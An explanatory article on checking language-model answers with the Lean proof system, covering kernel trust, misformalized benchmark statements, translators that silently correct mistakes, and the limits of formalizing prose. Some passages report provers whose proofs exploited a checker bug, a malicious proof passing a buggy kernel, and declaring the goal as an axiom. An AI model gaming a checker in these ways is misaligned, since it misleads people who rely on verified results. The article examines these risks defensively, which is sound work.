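Suppose a model answers a question with "The sum of two even numbers is even". To prove this in Lean, a programming language and proof system, someone first has to write it as a formal statement. In a beginner's guide from the Berlin research institute ZIB (2024), the formal statement is that for any integers a and b, if a and b are even, then a + b is even.

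"Even" needs a definition too. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, defines a number a as even if a = r + r for some r. According to LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Group.Even*, an older version used a = 2 × c. The two definitions are equivalent for integers. The program below uses the older definition and includes a complete proof.

```lean
def IsEven (n : Int) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_even (m n : Int) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
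    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨j + k, by omega⟩
```

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `def IsEven (n : Int) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k` | An integer n is even if there is an integer k with n = 2k. |
| `theorem sum_even (m n : Int)` | The theorem's name is sum_even, and m and n can be any integers. |
| `(hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n)` | The premises, labelled hm and hn, are that m and n are even. |
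| `IsEven (m + n) := by` | The conclusion is that m + n is even, and the proof starts here. |
| `obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hm` | Since m is even, take an integer j with m = 2j. |
| `obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hn` | Since n is even, take an integer k with n = 2k. |
| `exact ⟨j + k, by omega⟩` | The integer j + k shows that m + n is even. A built-in procedure, omega, proves that m + n = 2(j + k). |

If m is 6 and n is 10, then j is 3, k is 5, and the sum is 2 × 8. The proof uses letters instead of particular numbers, so it covers every pair of even integers.

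Lean builds the actual proof from the instructions in the last three lines, and its kernel (unrelated to the GPU kernels described earlier) then checks that proof. In Lean's logic, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. *Introduction to Lean*, a university lecture, uses this to prove that if P implies Q, and P holds, then Q holds. The proof takes a proof f of "P implies Q" and a proof p of P, and applies f to p. The kernel checks that f accepts a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. It would reject a proof that applied p to f instead.

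The kernel checks every step of `sum_even` in the same way, including those that omega generated. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) points out that users don't have to trust Lean's automation, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof the automation produces.

### What the checker's verdict guarantees

When the kernel accepts `sum_even`, it establishes that if two integers satisfy the definition of `IsEven`, so does their sum. Suppose someone uses the theorem to argue that two invoices, for 14 and 20 euros, have an even total. If the second invoice is really for 21 euros, the theorem is still true but does not apply, and the total is 35. The kernel has no access to the invoices, so a premise about the world needs other evidence.

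If the premises contradict each other, any conclusion follows. For example, "if m is both even and odd, then m = 1,000" has a valid proof because no integer meets the condition.

The kernel also doesn't check whether the theorem states what its author intended. If a typing error changed the 2 in the definition of `IsEven` to a 3, Lean would accept the same proof, but the theorem would be about multiples of three, although its name would still suggest even numbers. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, call the kernel's check a trust boundary, because people have to validate everything before and after it by other means. They found many faulty statements in widely used collections of formal problems.

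### What users still have to trust

Someone who relies on `sum_even` has to trust Lean's axioms, the checker and the definitions that `sum_even` uses, including `IsEven` and Lean's definitions of integers and addition.

Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists those behind a theorem. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, three are standard:

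- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that isn't empty.
- `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal when a proof groups them into classes.

The list of axioms also reveals unfinished proofs. A user can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean then records an extra axiom, `sorryAx`. The check mark that Lean's editor shows next to a proved theorem doesn't reveal whether the proof uses an earlier theorem that contains a "sorry". A user can also declare any statement as an axiom, including the one they want to prove, and then prove it in one line by citing that axiom.

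Some proofs need calculations that are too slow for the kernel. Lean can run these as compiled code and accept each result as an axiom. The main theorem in *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) depends on 1,215 such axioms in addition to Lean's three standard ones. Readers therefore also have to trust Lean's compiler, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements.

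The kernel can also have bugs. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a serious one could let someone prove the statement `False`, from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers fixed two such bugs in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Ramana Kumar discovered the other, which the developers fixed in a release six days later, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). A malicious program could exploit either bug to get a false theorem accepted.

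A proof exploiting Kumar's bug could pass even comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that might be deceptive. Comparator checks that the submitted theorem exactly matches a trusted copy of the statement and uses only permitted axioms. It can also run the proof through several independently written kernels, so a false proof has to pass all of them. Nanoda, an independent checker, did not have Kumar's bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Developers have since fixed both bugs.

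Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, compared more than 30 checkers in late November 2026. Lean's official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones, while some other checkers accepted invalid proofs. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, plans to make rechecking proofs with several kernels routine by February 2027.

### Why the generator need not be repeatable

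The kernel checks only the finished proof, so a proof found by random search is as good as any other. If each of a model's attempts has a 2% chance of producing a valid proof, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one. Failed attempts don't count against a valid proof, whereas in a majority vote they could outnumber it.

On Bay and Yearick's competition problems, voting often failed to select a right answer that the model had sampled. If the model could write formal proofs of its right answers, a checker could identify those answers even when they were rare.

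*Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), which used automated search to settle questions in algebra, relies on this division of labour. Its search programs can miss a result or submit a faulty proof, but they can't make a false theorem pass the kernel. Checking a proof can be fast. The official kernel took about 11 minutes to check a 1.5-gigabyte file of proofs about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow, according to the Kernel Arena.

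More attempts do increase the risk if the checking process has a flaw, because a search can find the flaw instead of a proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success even though the kernel had not checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

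### Proving that a program is correct

A proof about a program can cover every possible input, but it is only as useful as the specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items out of order.

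The missing condition is that the output must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. For a program f that takes a list of integers and returns another, the full specification in Lean could be:

```lean
def Sorts (f : List Int → List Int) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (f xs) ∧ List.Perm (f xs) xs
```

The first line defines `Sorts` as a property of such a program. The second requires that, for every list `xs`, no item in the output is larger than a later one and the output is a rearrangement of `xs`. The table applies both conditions to possible outputs for the input 3, 1, 2, 1.

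| Output | In order | Same items |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Yes | No |
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | No, because a 1 is missing |
| 3, 1, 2, 1 | No | Yes |
| 1, 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes |

For a list of integers, only one output meets both conditions. But the specification doesn't limit running time, so a program that tries arrangements one by one until it finds an ordered one also meets the specification, even though a list of 20 different items has about 2.4 billion billion arrangements.

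Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the same method applied to cryptographic software in everyday use. The specification comes from a published standard, and a tool translates the program, written in the language Rust, into a mathematical model. A Lean proof then shows that the model meets the specification. Users still have to trust the translation and the compiler that turns the Rust code into instructions for the computer.

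### Proving an answer and proving a model

Proving that one output is correct is much easier than proving that a model always answers correctly. To verify that 1, 1, 2, 3 is the sorted version of 3, 1, 2, 1, a checker only has to compare two short lists. A proof that a language model sorts every list correctly would have to cover its billions of weights and every possible wording of the request. It is usually more practical to let an unreliable model write an answer or a program and then prove the result correct.

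Researchers have proved some properties of neural networks directly. Many networks consist of units that compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and adds the outputs of two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Each output is at most 1, so adding the two limits shows that the sum is at most 2. To prove that the sum never exceeds 1, a program can consider two cases. The sum is x if x is at least 0, and −x if x is negative. Either way, it is at most 1. In a larger network, every unit can double the number of cases, so with 300 units there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

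In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that avoids most of this splitting. They applied it to 45 networks, each with 300 such units, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. For many of the networks, they proved that, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network never outputs advice that no action is needed when another aircraft approaches from directly ahead.

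Later tools have handled much larger image classifiers, including one with more than 100 million parameters in a 2022 competition. These proofs typically show that a network's label for one image stays the same if the pixels change by no more than a small amount. If the network labels a photo of a dog as "cat", such a proof shows only that it would repeat the mistake on nearly identical photos. Many of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, so rounding errors can invalidate the guarantee.

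Proofs about transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have covered simpler tasks. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for 151 tiny transformers trained to find the largest of a few numbers. Qin and colleagues' proof for Vosti applies to far larger models, but it covers repeatability rather than correctness. Nobody has proved that a general-purpose language model always answers correctly, or specified what counts as a correct answer to every question people ask it.

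### What the limits from logic rule out

Several theorems show that no general method can settle every mathematical question or verify every program, but people can still prove particular answers correct.

| Theorem | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's first incompleteness theorem | A consistent system of axioms, which a program could list, that settles every statement of arithmetic | Proving many particular statements |
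| Gödel's second incompleteness theorem | Such a system proving its own consistency | Proving its consistency in a stronger system |
| Tarski's undefinability theorem | A formula of arithmetic that is true of exactly the true statements of arithmetic | Defining arithmetical truth in a richer language |
| Turing's halting theorem | A program that decides, for every program and input, whether the program will stop | Proving that a particular program stops |
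| Rice's theorem | A program that decides, for every program, whether its results have a given property, if some programs have the property and others don't | Proving that a particular program has it |

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent system with basic arithmetic, so if Lean's logic is consistent, there are statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Stronger axioms can settle them. For example, Goodstein's theorem, which concerns certain sequences of whole numbers, can't be proved from the usual axioms of arithmetic but can be proved in standard set theory. Gödel's second theorem implies that Lean can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, in which case it can prove anything. This is why the soundness of Lean's logic still has to be trusted.

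Tarski's theorem rules out a single arithmetical test for the truth of all statements of arithmetic. Proving that 13 is prime doesn't require such a test, because one can state and prove the claim directly.

To prove the halting theorem, suppose a program H could always tell whether any given program stops on any given input. Then a program D could take another program's code and use H to check whether that program stops when given its own code. If H's answer is yes, D runs forever, and if the answer is no, D stops. When D is given its own code, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is impossible, so H can't exist. It is still easy to prove that some programs stop, such as one that prints one word and exits.

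Rice's theorem extends this to properties such as sorting correctly. No program can take arbitrary code and always decide whether it sorts correctly, but people have proved many particular sorting programs correct.

The halting theorem and Rice's theorem concern programs that can take inputs of any length. A deterministic model with fixed limits on the length of its prompts and replies has finitely many inputs, so a program could in principle check the model's reply to each one against a specification, if one existed. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to check individually.

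A failed search for a proof doesn't show that a statement is false. A program that checks all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find a proof if one exists, and will otherwise run forever. No general method can tell in every case which will happen. If the program finds no proof within an hour, the proof may be too long for the search to have reached, the axioms may not settle the statement, or the statement may be false. Fermat's last theorem is true, but it had no known proof for more than 350 years.

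Showing that a statement is false means proving its negation, often by finding a counterexample. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n is false. The expression is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A checker can verify this counterexample as reliably as any other proof.

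## How can we tell whether a formal statement means what the sentence means?

Problem B3 of the 2017 Putnam, a North American mathematics competition for university students, concerns functions of the form f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + …, where every coefficient is 0 or 1. The task is to prove that if f(2/3) = 3/2, then f(1/2) is irrational. The Lean version in PutnamBench, a collection of such problems, ended with `Irrational (f 1/2)`. Lean applies a function before it divides, so the theorem stated that f(1)/2 is irrational, rather than f(1/2).

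The resulting claim is false. Suppose only finitely many coefficients were 1, the last one belonging to xᴺ. Multiplying both sides of f(2/3) = 3/2 by 2 × 3ᴺ would then give an even number on the left and the odd number 3ᴺ⁺¹ on the right. So infinitely many coefficients are 1, and f(1) is a sum of infinitely many ones, which doesn't converge. Lean assigns 0 to such a sum, so f(1)/2 is 0, a rational number. Writing `f (1/2)` fixes the statement.

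*MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that exposed this fault. The system coordinates several language-model agents that write Lean proofs and, when a theorem looks false, try to prove its negation. They disproved 22 benchmark statements this way. According to the descriptions of these statements, 16 were false because of translation mistakes. The other six matched their sources, but the sources were wrong, two of them deliberately.

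Some of the translation mistakes went beyond notation. Another Putnam problem asks for proof that five points on a circle have the greatest total distance between pairs exactly when they form a regular pentagon. The Lean version replaced "regular pentagon" with the condition that someone could visit all five points and return to the start in five steps of equal length. Five points at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with two corners used twice, also meet that condition.

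People may notice a mistake that makes a formal statement false, because every attempted proof fails, but a mistake that makes the statement easier to prove can stay hidden because the proof checker accepts the proof.

### How common faulty statements are

The rate of unfaithful statements depends on the collection and on who judges it. *Ground False*, an audit of 367 Lean statements from the benchmark ProofNet, found 204 of them unfaithful, or 56%. Of these, 104 were mathematically false, and the other 100 differed from their sources without being false. *Ground False* notes that judgments of faithfulness are subjective, so other reviewers might have reached a different total.

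Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 findings. Most of the checkers look for operations that behave unexpectedly in Lean. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3 instead of 2. When a statement contains a − b, a checker tries to prove that b is no larger than a, and it reports a finding if it can't. The condition may still hold when the checker fails to prove it, so a finding does not necessarily mean that the problem is faulty. On one benchmark, a language model that read the surrounding code dismissed 35% of the findings.

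The same fault can also count more than once, because the 13 variants include seven versions of a single benchmark, miniF2F, and one statement can trigger several checkers. But the checkers miss many faults, such as a forgotten condition, that involve no suspicious operation.

Only 398 of the findings came with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong (the paper says 399 in one place). About half of these seem to reflect the use of axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench, which had 199 findings about them. Axioms can let a prover cite a claim instead of proving it. So even the certified findings don't give an error rate for a typical benchmark.

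Faulty formal statements can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 statements with certified faults, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. But scores fell when they tested provers on a corrected version of ProofNet, because some of the original statements had been too weak.

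*Formal Conjectures* (2026) gives more detail about causes. It describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, hosted by Google DeepMind, of which 1,642 are open research problems. It defines a misformalization as a formal statement that doesn't faithfully capture the intended mathematical one. Contributors have fixed 291 of them, and the paper sorts these into three levels:

- At the translation level, the original text was accurate and explicit, and the person or model translating it made the mistake.
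- At the underspecified level, the original was accurate but left out a detail.
- At the source level, the original text was not what its author intended.

| Level | Type | Number fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | A closing bracket was in the wrong place |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" included the zeros above a polynomial's highest power, so no polynomial qualified |
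| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | The Lean version omitted a condition that the source included |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 | The source was asking only about sufficiently large numbers |
| Source | Reporting | 15 | A later version of the problem dropped "at most" |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 | The source contained a mathematical error |

Notation errors like the one in the Putnam problem made up only 3% of the total. Semantic and misrepresentation errors together made up 84%, and finding those requires working out what the Lean statement implies. These counts cover only faults that people found and fixed. In a separate check of 100 statements, 14 were unfaithful. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. The paper treats 14% as a lower bound.

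The collection's contributors look for misformalizations partly by testing definitions. For a definition of "prime", they might prove that 13 is prime and 15 isn't. A definition that meant "odd" would pass the first test but fail the second. Automated provers also regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and when they succeed on an open problem, it's usually because the statement was misformalized.

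### Erdős Problem 124

In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. Nguyễn (2025) shared the news on a forum for Lean users in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone familiar with Erdős's problems first had to confirm that the formal statement was right.

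Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, then explained that Erdős had asked two versions. Aristotle had proved the easier one, which appeared in two problem collections in 1997. The proof did not seem to address the harder one, from a 1996 paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind in 1997 and written it down incorrectly.

Accounts differ on whether this was a misformalization. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it was, because the statement was weaker than Erdős intended. Bloom considers the Lean version a correct formalization of a problem that Erdős posed in at least one source. *Formal Conjectures* adds that the Lean statement contained an unintended extra assumption that the proof didn't use.

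The disagreement is largely about whether the formal statement should match the text published in 1997 or what Erdős meant. The proof resolves the problem as published, but nobody can be sure whether it resolves the problem Erdős had in mind. A reader who only learns that "Problem 124" has a machine-checked proof can't tell which version it covers.

### Statements written before the proof

It helps to agree on the formal statement before anyone has a proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean proof used the statement already in the collection, with only technical changes, such as to notation and imported files. The official prize problem lists four alternatives, and the Lean statement shows that the proof establishes two of them.

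The collection played the same role for two other results from 2026: a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and a solution to the Hopf problem, which asks whether a six-dimensional sphere can have a complex structure. In both cases, a formal proof of the existing statement confirmed an informal announcement.

This practice prevents people from adjusting a statement, even unintentionally, to fit the proof they have. It also gives other mathematicians time to find faults. But an old statement can still be wrong. The faulty Putnam statement was in a public benchmark before MAESTRO disproved it. The maintainers of the DeepMind collection still inspect every claimed solution to an open problem by hand.

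Most answers from a language model have no existing formal statement. To formally check the reply to a new question, a person or, more often, another model has to translate the reply into one.

### Translators that correct mistakes

A translator used for checking has to preserve the mistakes in the original. Suppose a model writes that 2 × 54 = 118, and the translator turns this into the Lean statement 2 × 54 = 108. Lean will accept a proof of that statement, and the user will see a wrong answer marked as verified. The translator StepFun made this exact change in tests reported in *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026).

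Translating an invalid step into a true formal statement is called silent correction. The opposite failure, error induction, is translating a valid step into a false formal statement.

| | True formal statement | False formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid step** | Validity preserved | Error induction |
| **Invalid step** | Silent correction | Invalidity preserved |

To measure both failures, Cornish and colleagues split 1,179 mathematical solutions that human experts had marked error-free into 12,784 reasoning steps. GPT-5.2 wrote a subtly wrong copy of each step. Three models judged that 97.8% of the copies were wrong as intended, and human annotators agreed with one of those models on 95.9% of a sample of 219.

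Eight systems then translated every step and its corrupted copy into Lean. Four were small models trained for this task: Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun. The others were the general-purpose models Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus. An automated prover tried to prove each formal statement and its negation. If it proved a statement translated from a corrupted step, the translator had almost certainly corrected the mistake.

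The benchmark combines the failures into a lower bound on how often a system is unfaithful:

lower bound = ½ × (share of valid steps disproved) + ½ × (share of corrupted steps proved) + (share of all translations that failed)

Suppose a system translates 1,000 valid steps and their 1,000 corrupted copies. The prover disproves 50 of the valid steps and proves 300 of the corrupted ones, and another 100 translations produce no usable Lean. The lower bound on the translation failure rate is then 2.5% + 15% + 5% = 22.5% of the 2,000 translations. The actual rate may be higher because the prover may fail to settle some statements, and because a translation can be true when it should be and still be about something else.

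Goedel had the lowest overall rate of error induction among the four specialised systems, and the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder of the four problem sets. When a simple program rather than GPT-5.2 corrupted the steps, mostly by changing numbers and operators, the share of corrupted steps that Goedel made provable was 9 to 11 percentage points higher on those three sets.

Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training translators to produce statements with correct proofs. If all the training sentences are true, a system that translates what is written and a system that writes the nearest true statement get the same results, so the training doesn't favour the first over the second. But when a sentence is false, the second system corrects the mistake.

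This explanation is plausible, but the study did not train any systems to test it. The scoring may also explain part of the pattern. A translation that isn't usable Lean can't count as a silent correction, and Goedel failed less often than the other specialised systems, so it had more opportunities to correct a step.

The general-purpose models all corrected mistakes less often than the specialised ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored better overall than Goedel on every set of problems. Their prompt told them not to correct errors and included examples of false statements translated as written, which probably helped. The result at least shows that a system can translate valid steps well without correcting as many invalid ones as the specialised models did.

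Translators changed the statements in several ways. One corrupted step was that if x is a real number with 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). Kimina declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false conclusion followed from an impossible premise. Another corrupted step gave the length of a line segment as 12 units instead of 13. GPT 5.2 left out the geometry and wrote the statement 12 = 12. Claude Opus 4.7 once added a false equation as a premise and also made it the conclusion.

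Silent correction also occurs with real mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that helps students check their proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged that it handled 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%) unfaithfully, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%). In 12 cases, a student made a small error, such as multiplying two matrices of incompatible sizes. The faithful translation didn't compile, so the system automatically revised it until it did, which removed the student's error. Requiring every translation to compile can therefore cause silent correction even without special training.

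### Translating the formal statement back

The simplest automatic check is to show a language model both the sentence and the formal statement and ask whether they match. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labelled faults in 92 problems, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person would still have to sort through many false alarms.

The sentence may also bias the model's reading of the formal statement. If the sentence is about f(1/2), the model may read f(1/2) into the Lean code. claimcheck, the tool by Amster and colleagues, is designed to avoid this by splitting the work. One model translates the formal text into English without being given the original requirement. Another model compares the translation with the requirement and judges whether they express the same guarantee. In the tool's best version, the second model isn't given the formal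 text.

For the Putnam problem, a good back-translation would be "half of f(1) is irrational", which is easy to distinguish from "f(1/2) is irrational".

Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text. The formal texts were in Lean, in the similar proof systems Isabelle and Rocq, and in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. They made unfaithful pairs by damaging correct ones, for example by negating a theorem or changing a number. To keep a judge from scoring well just by noticing signs of editing, they also rewrote many formal texts without changing the meaning, for example by replacing "P" with "not not P". These rewrites count as faithful and make up about a third of the collection.

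The main measure, macro recall, is the average of the share of faithful pairs that the judge accepts and the share of unfaithful pairs that it rejects. A judge that accepts every pair scores 50%.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Single call with extra guidance | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

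The extra guidance listed harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch. The judge in claimcheck also received this list, so the fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where the gain is 4 to 6 percentage points.

The tool worked less well when the first model could see the requirement. Macro recall fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and the share of unfaithful pairs that the tool rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. One would expect both drops if the back-translation had started to echo the requirement.

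Most of claimcheck's gain comes from accepting more faithful pairs, but on Lean it also accepts more unfaithful ones. The single call with guidance rejected 95.9% of the unfaithful Lean pairs, while claimcheck rejected 88.4%. If the same rates applied to 1,000 Lean statements, 100 of them unfaithful, the single call would accept about 4 unfaithful statements and reject about 265 faithful ones. claimcheck would accept about 12 unfaithful statements and reject about 113 faithful ones. Someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting a wrong statement might prefer the single call despite its lower score.

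The advantage also depends on the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91% to 95% in a single call without guidance. A version of claimcheck whose judge also saw the formal text beat Gemini's single call with guidance by at most about one point. Many of the deliberate errors were also easy to spot. In the Isabelle set, 92% of the unfaithful theorems were negations of the correct ones.

An earlier comparison by Xuejun Yu and colleagues, which Amster and colleagues cite, favoured the direct method, in which a judge sees both texts. It used Lean statements that models had written and people had labelled. The direct method scored 0.85 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms, while back-translation scored 0.65. Both methods used an older model, DeepSeek-V3. The faults in that test were real, so the result gives reason to doubt that claimcheck's advantage will always hold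 outside its own benchmark.

Back-translation can miss errors because the model translating Lean back into English can correct a mistake, just as a translator into Lean can. For example, Lean parses `f 1/2` as `(f 1)/2`. If the model writes "f(1/2)" instead, the two English texts match and the error goes undetected.

### Agreement between translations

Some methods compare several formal versions of the same text to find disagreements. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett tried round-trip translation on Texas statutes. As Amster and colleagues describe the method, a model formalizes a statute, translates the result back into English and formalizes that English again. A solver, a program that settles logical questions automatically, then checks whether the two formal versions agree. If they don't, a model identifies the step that went wrong.

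The solver's answer can be fully rigorous, but the solver compares only the two formal versions. Suppose a statute gives tenants "no more than 30 days" to respond, and the model formalizes this as fewer than 30 days. An accurate back-translation would be "fewer than 30 days", and formalizing that gives the same condition. The round trip succeeds, although the formal rule wrongly excludes a response on day 30. The more accurate the back-translation and second formalization are, the more likely this kind of error is to pass. Comparing the back-translation with the original statute, as claimcheck would, could reveal the error.

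In repeated formalization, a model formalizes the same sentence several times, and a program checks whether the versions are equivalent. This requires no back-translation. Researchers have tried it on requirements for medical devices. Consider the invented requirement "The pump must stop and sound an alarm within five seconds." If three of five versions apply the time limit to both actions and two apply it only to the alarm, the disagreement reveals an ambiguity that the requirement's author can resolve. If all five apply it only to the alarm but the author meant both, the check misses the error.

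These methods have the same problem as majority voting on answers, because unfaithful translations can also agree. If a model misreads a sentence in the same way 95% of the time, five independent samples will all contain that misreading 77% of the time. If generation is deterministic and the prompt doesn't change, all five translations will match whether or not they are faithful.

Silent corrections may well be the same across runs and models, because a false equation often has one obvious correction, such as replacing 118 with 108. Cornish and colleagues also ran the specialised translators with greedy decoding, so a second run would normally give the same corrected statement.

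As with answers, it can help to use different models or change the input. For example, a tester can insert an error into a sentence and check whether the translation keeps it, which is the idea behind FaithformBench. A translator that turns both "2 × 54 = 108" and "2 × 54 = 118" into the same true statement is unreliable for this purpose, however often it repeats the result.

### Why the comparison of meaning has no formal proof

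Lean can prove that two formal statements are equivalent, but an English sentence is not a formal statement. To prove that a theorem matches the sentence "The sum of two even numbers is even", someone would first have to express the sentence's meaning in a formal language, and this second formalization may also be unfaithful. A proof that the two are equivalent shows that they are either both right or both wrong about when the claim holds, but it doesn't show which.

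If an expert has already written and reviewed a formal version of a sentence, proving that a new version is equivalent can transfer some of the trust in the expert's version to the new one. Most new sentences have no such reference version.

Equivalence is also weaker than having the same meaning. Any two proved theorems are logically equivalent, so Lean can prove that 2 + 2 = 4 if and only if there are infinitely many primes, although the two statements are about different things. Cornish and colleagues give the extreme example of a translator that turns every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid step into 0 = 1. It would get a perfect score on their benchmark while discarding nearly all of the steps' content.

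Equivalence is more informative for definitions, because it has to hold for every input. For example, Mathlib's current and older definitions of "even" cover the same integers. But someone still has to decide whether these are the numbers people mean by "even".

So a person or a model that understands both texts always has to make the final judgment. *Formal Conjectures* requires human reviewers with expertise in both Lean and the relevant area of mathematics. A mathematician who doesn't know how Lean handles `f 1/2` could easily miss the fault in the Putnam statement, and a Lean expert who doesn't know the field could easily miss that a problem was only about sufficiently large numbers.

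## Why is open-ended prose hard to specify formally?

Formalization depends on words having agreed, exact meanings, as "even" and "prime" do in mathematics. Most language model answers use words that nobody has defined so exactly. Suppose someone asks a model about their local library, and it replies, "The city library opened in 1911, is open on Sundays, is large, and is the best place to study."

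The answer joins four claims with "and", so it is true if all four are. Each claim has a plausible formula, with L standing for the library:

| Claim | Possible formula | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1911 | YearOpened(L) = 1911 | A record of the date |
| It is open on Sundays | For every day d, if d is a Sunday, then Open(L, d) | The period and the exceptions |
| It is large | Size(L) > t | A measure of size and a value for t |
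| It is the best place to study | For every other place p, Score(L) > Score(p) | A way to score places |

A proof checker could work with all four formulas, but it can't supply anything in the last column.

### A record, two meanings and a date

Logic alone cannot prove that a library opened in 1911, so a proof needs a premise, such as an entry in the city archive. The proof is then trivial, and its value depends on whether the archive is accurate.

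The formula also has to specify what opened. Suppose the library began lending books from rented rooms in 1889 and moved into its present building in 1911. The claim would be true of the building but false of the organization. *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu, 2025) discusses words like "library" that have several related senses. One of its examples is a school that celebrated its centenary and then burned down. The organization had the centenary and the building burned, yet the sentence uses "school" only once and sounds natural. A speaker can leave the sense unspecified, but someone who writes YearOpened(L) has to decide whether L is the building or the organization.

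This is a form of ambiguity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) describes as having more than one legitimate interpretation. Sentence structure can cause it too. "Every man loves a woman" can mean that each man loves some woman or other, or that all men love the same woman. In logic these are different formulas:

∀m ∃w Loves(m, w)  and  ∃w ∀m Loves(m, w)

The first means that for every man m there is a woman w whom he loves. The second means that there is one woman w whom every man loves. The second implies the first, but not vice versa, so a translator who picks the wrong one can prove too much or too little. The encyclopedia also cites a US court case, *Smith v. United States*, about a law that punished using a firearm in a crime. The court had to decide whether trading a gun for drugs counted as using it, and anyone formalizing that law would have had to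 decide the same thing.

A sentence can also leave out a detail without being ambiguous. "I'm visiting one of my sisters" has one meaning, although it doesn't specify which sister. Similarly, "open on Sundays" doesn't specify the hours, so a formula that required the library to be open all day would add a condition that isn't in the sentence.

The Sunday claim also depends on context. Liu explains that words such as "I", "today" and "here" have a fixed rule for what they refer to in each situation. The present tense in "is open" works similarly, and "the city library" refers to different libraries in different cities. A formula therefore has to specify a place and a date, for example by referring to the schedule in force in Leeds on 5 December 2026. If the city ends Sunday opening in January, the same sentence will become false.

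The formula for Sundays is false if the library closes on even one Sunday, such as Easter, but most people would still accept the English sentence. A translator can add "except on public holidays", but then has to decide whether a week of repairs or a staff strike also counts as an exception.

### "Large" and "best"

A vague word has borderline cases, in which it is unclear whether the word applies. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, compares "Mary has 11 siblings", which anyone can check by counting, with "Mary has many siblings", which can remain unclear after the count. He analyses "tall" as "taller than t", where t is an open threshold. "Large" fits the same pattern, and it also leaves open whether size means floor area, number of seats or number of books.

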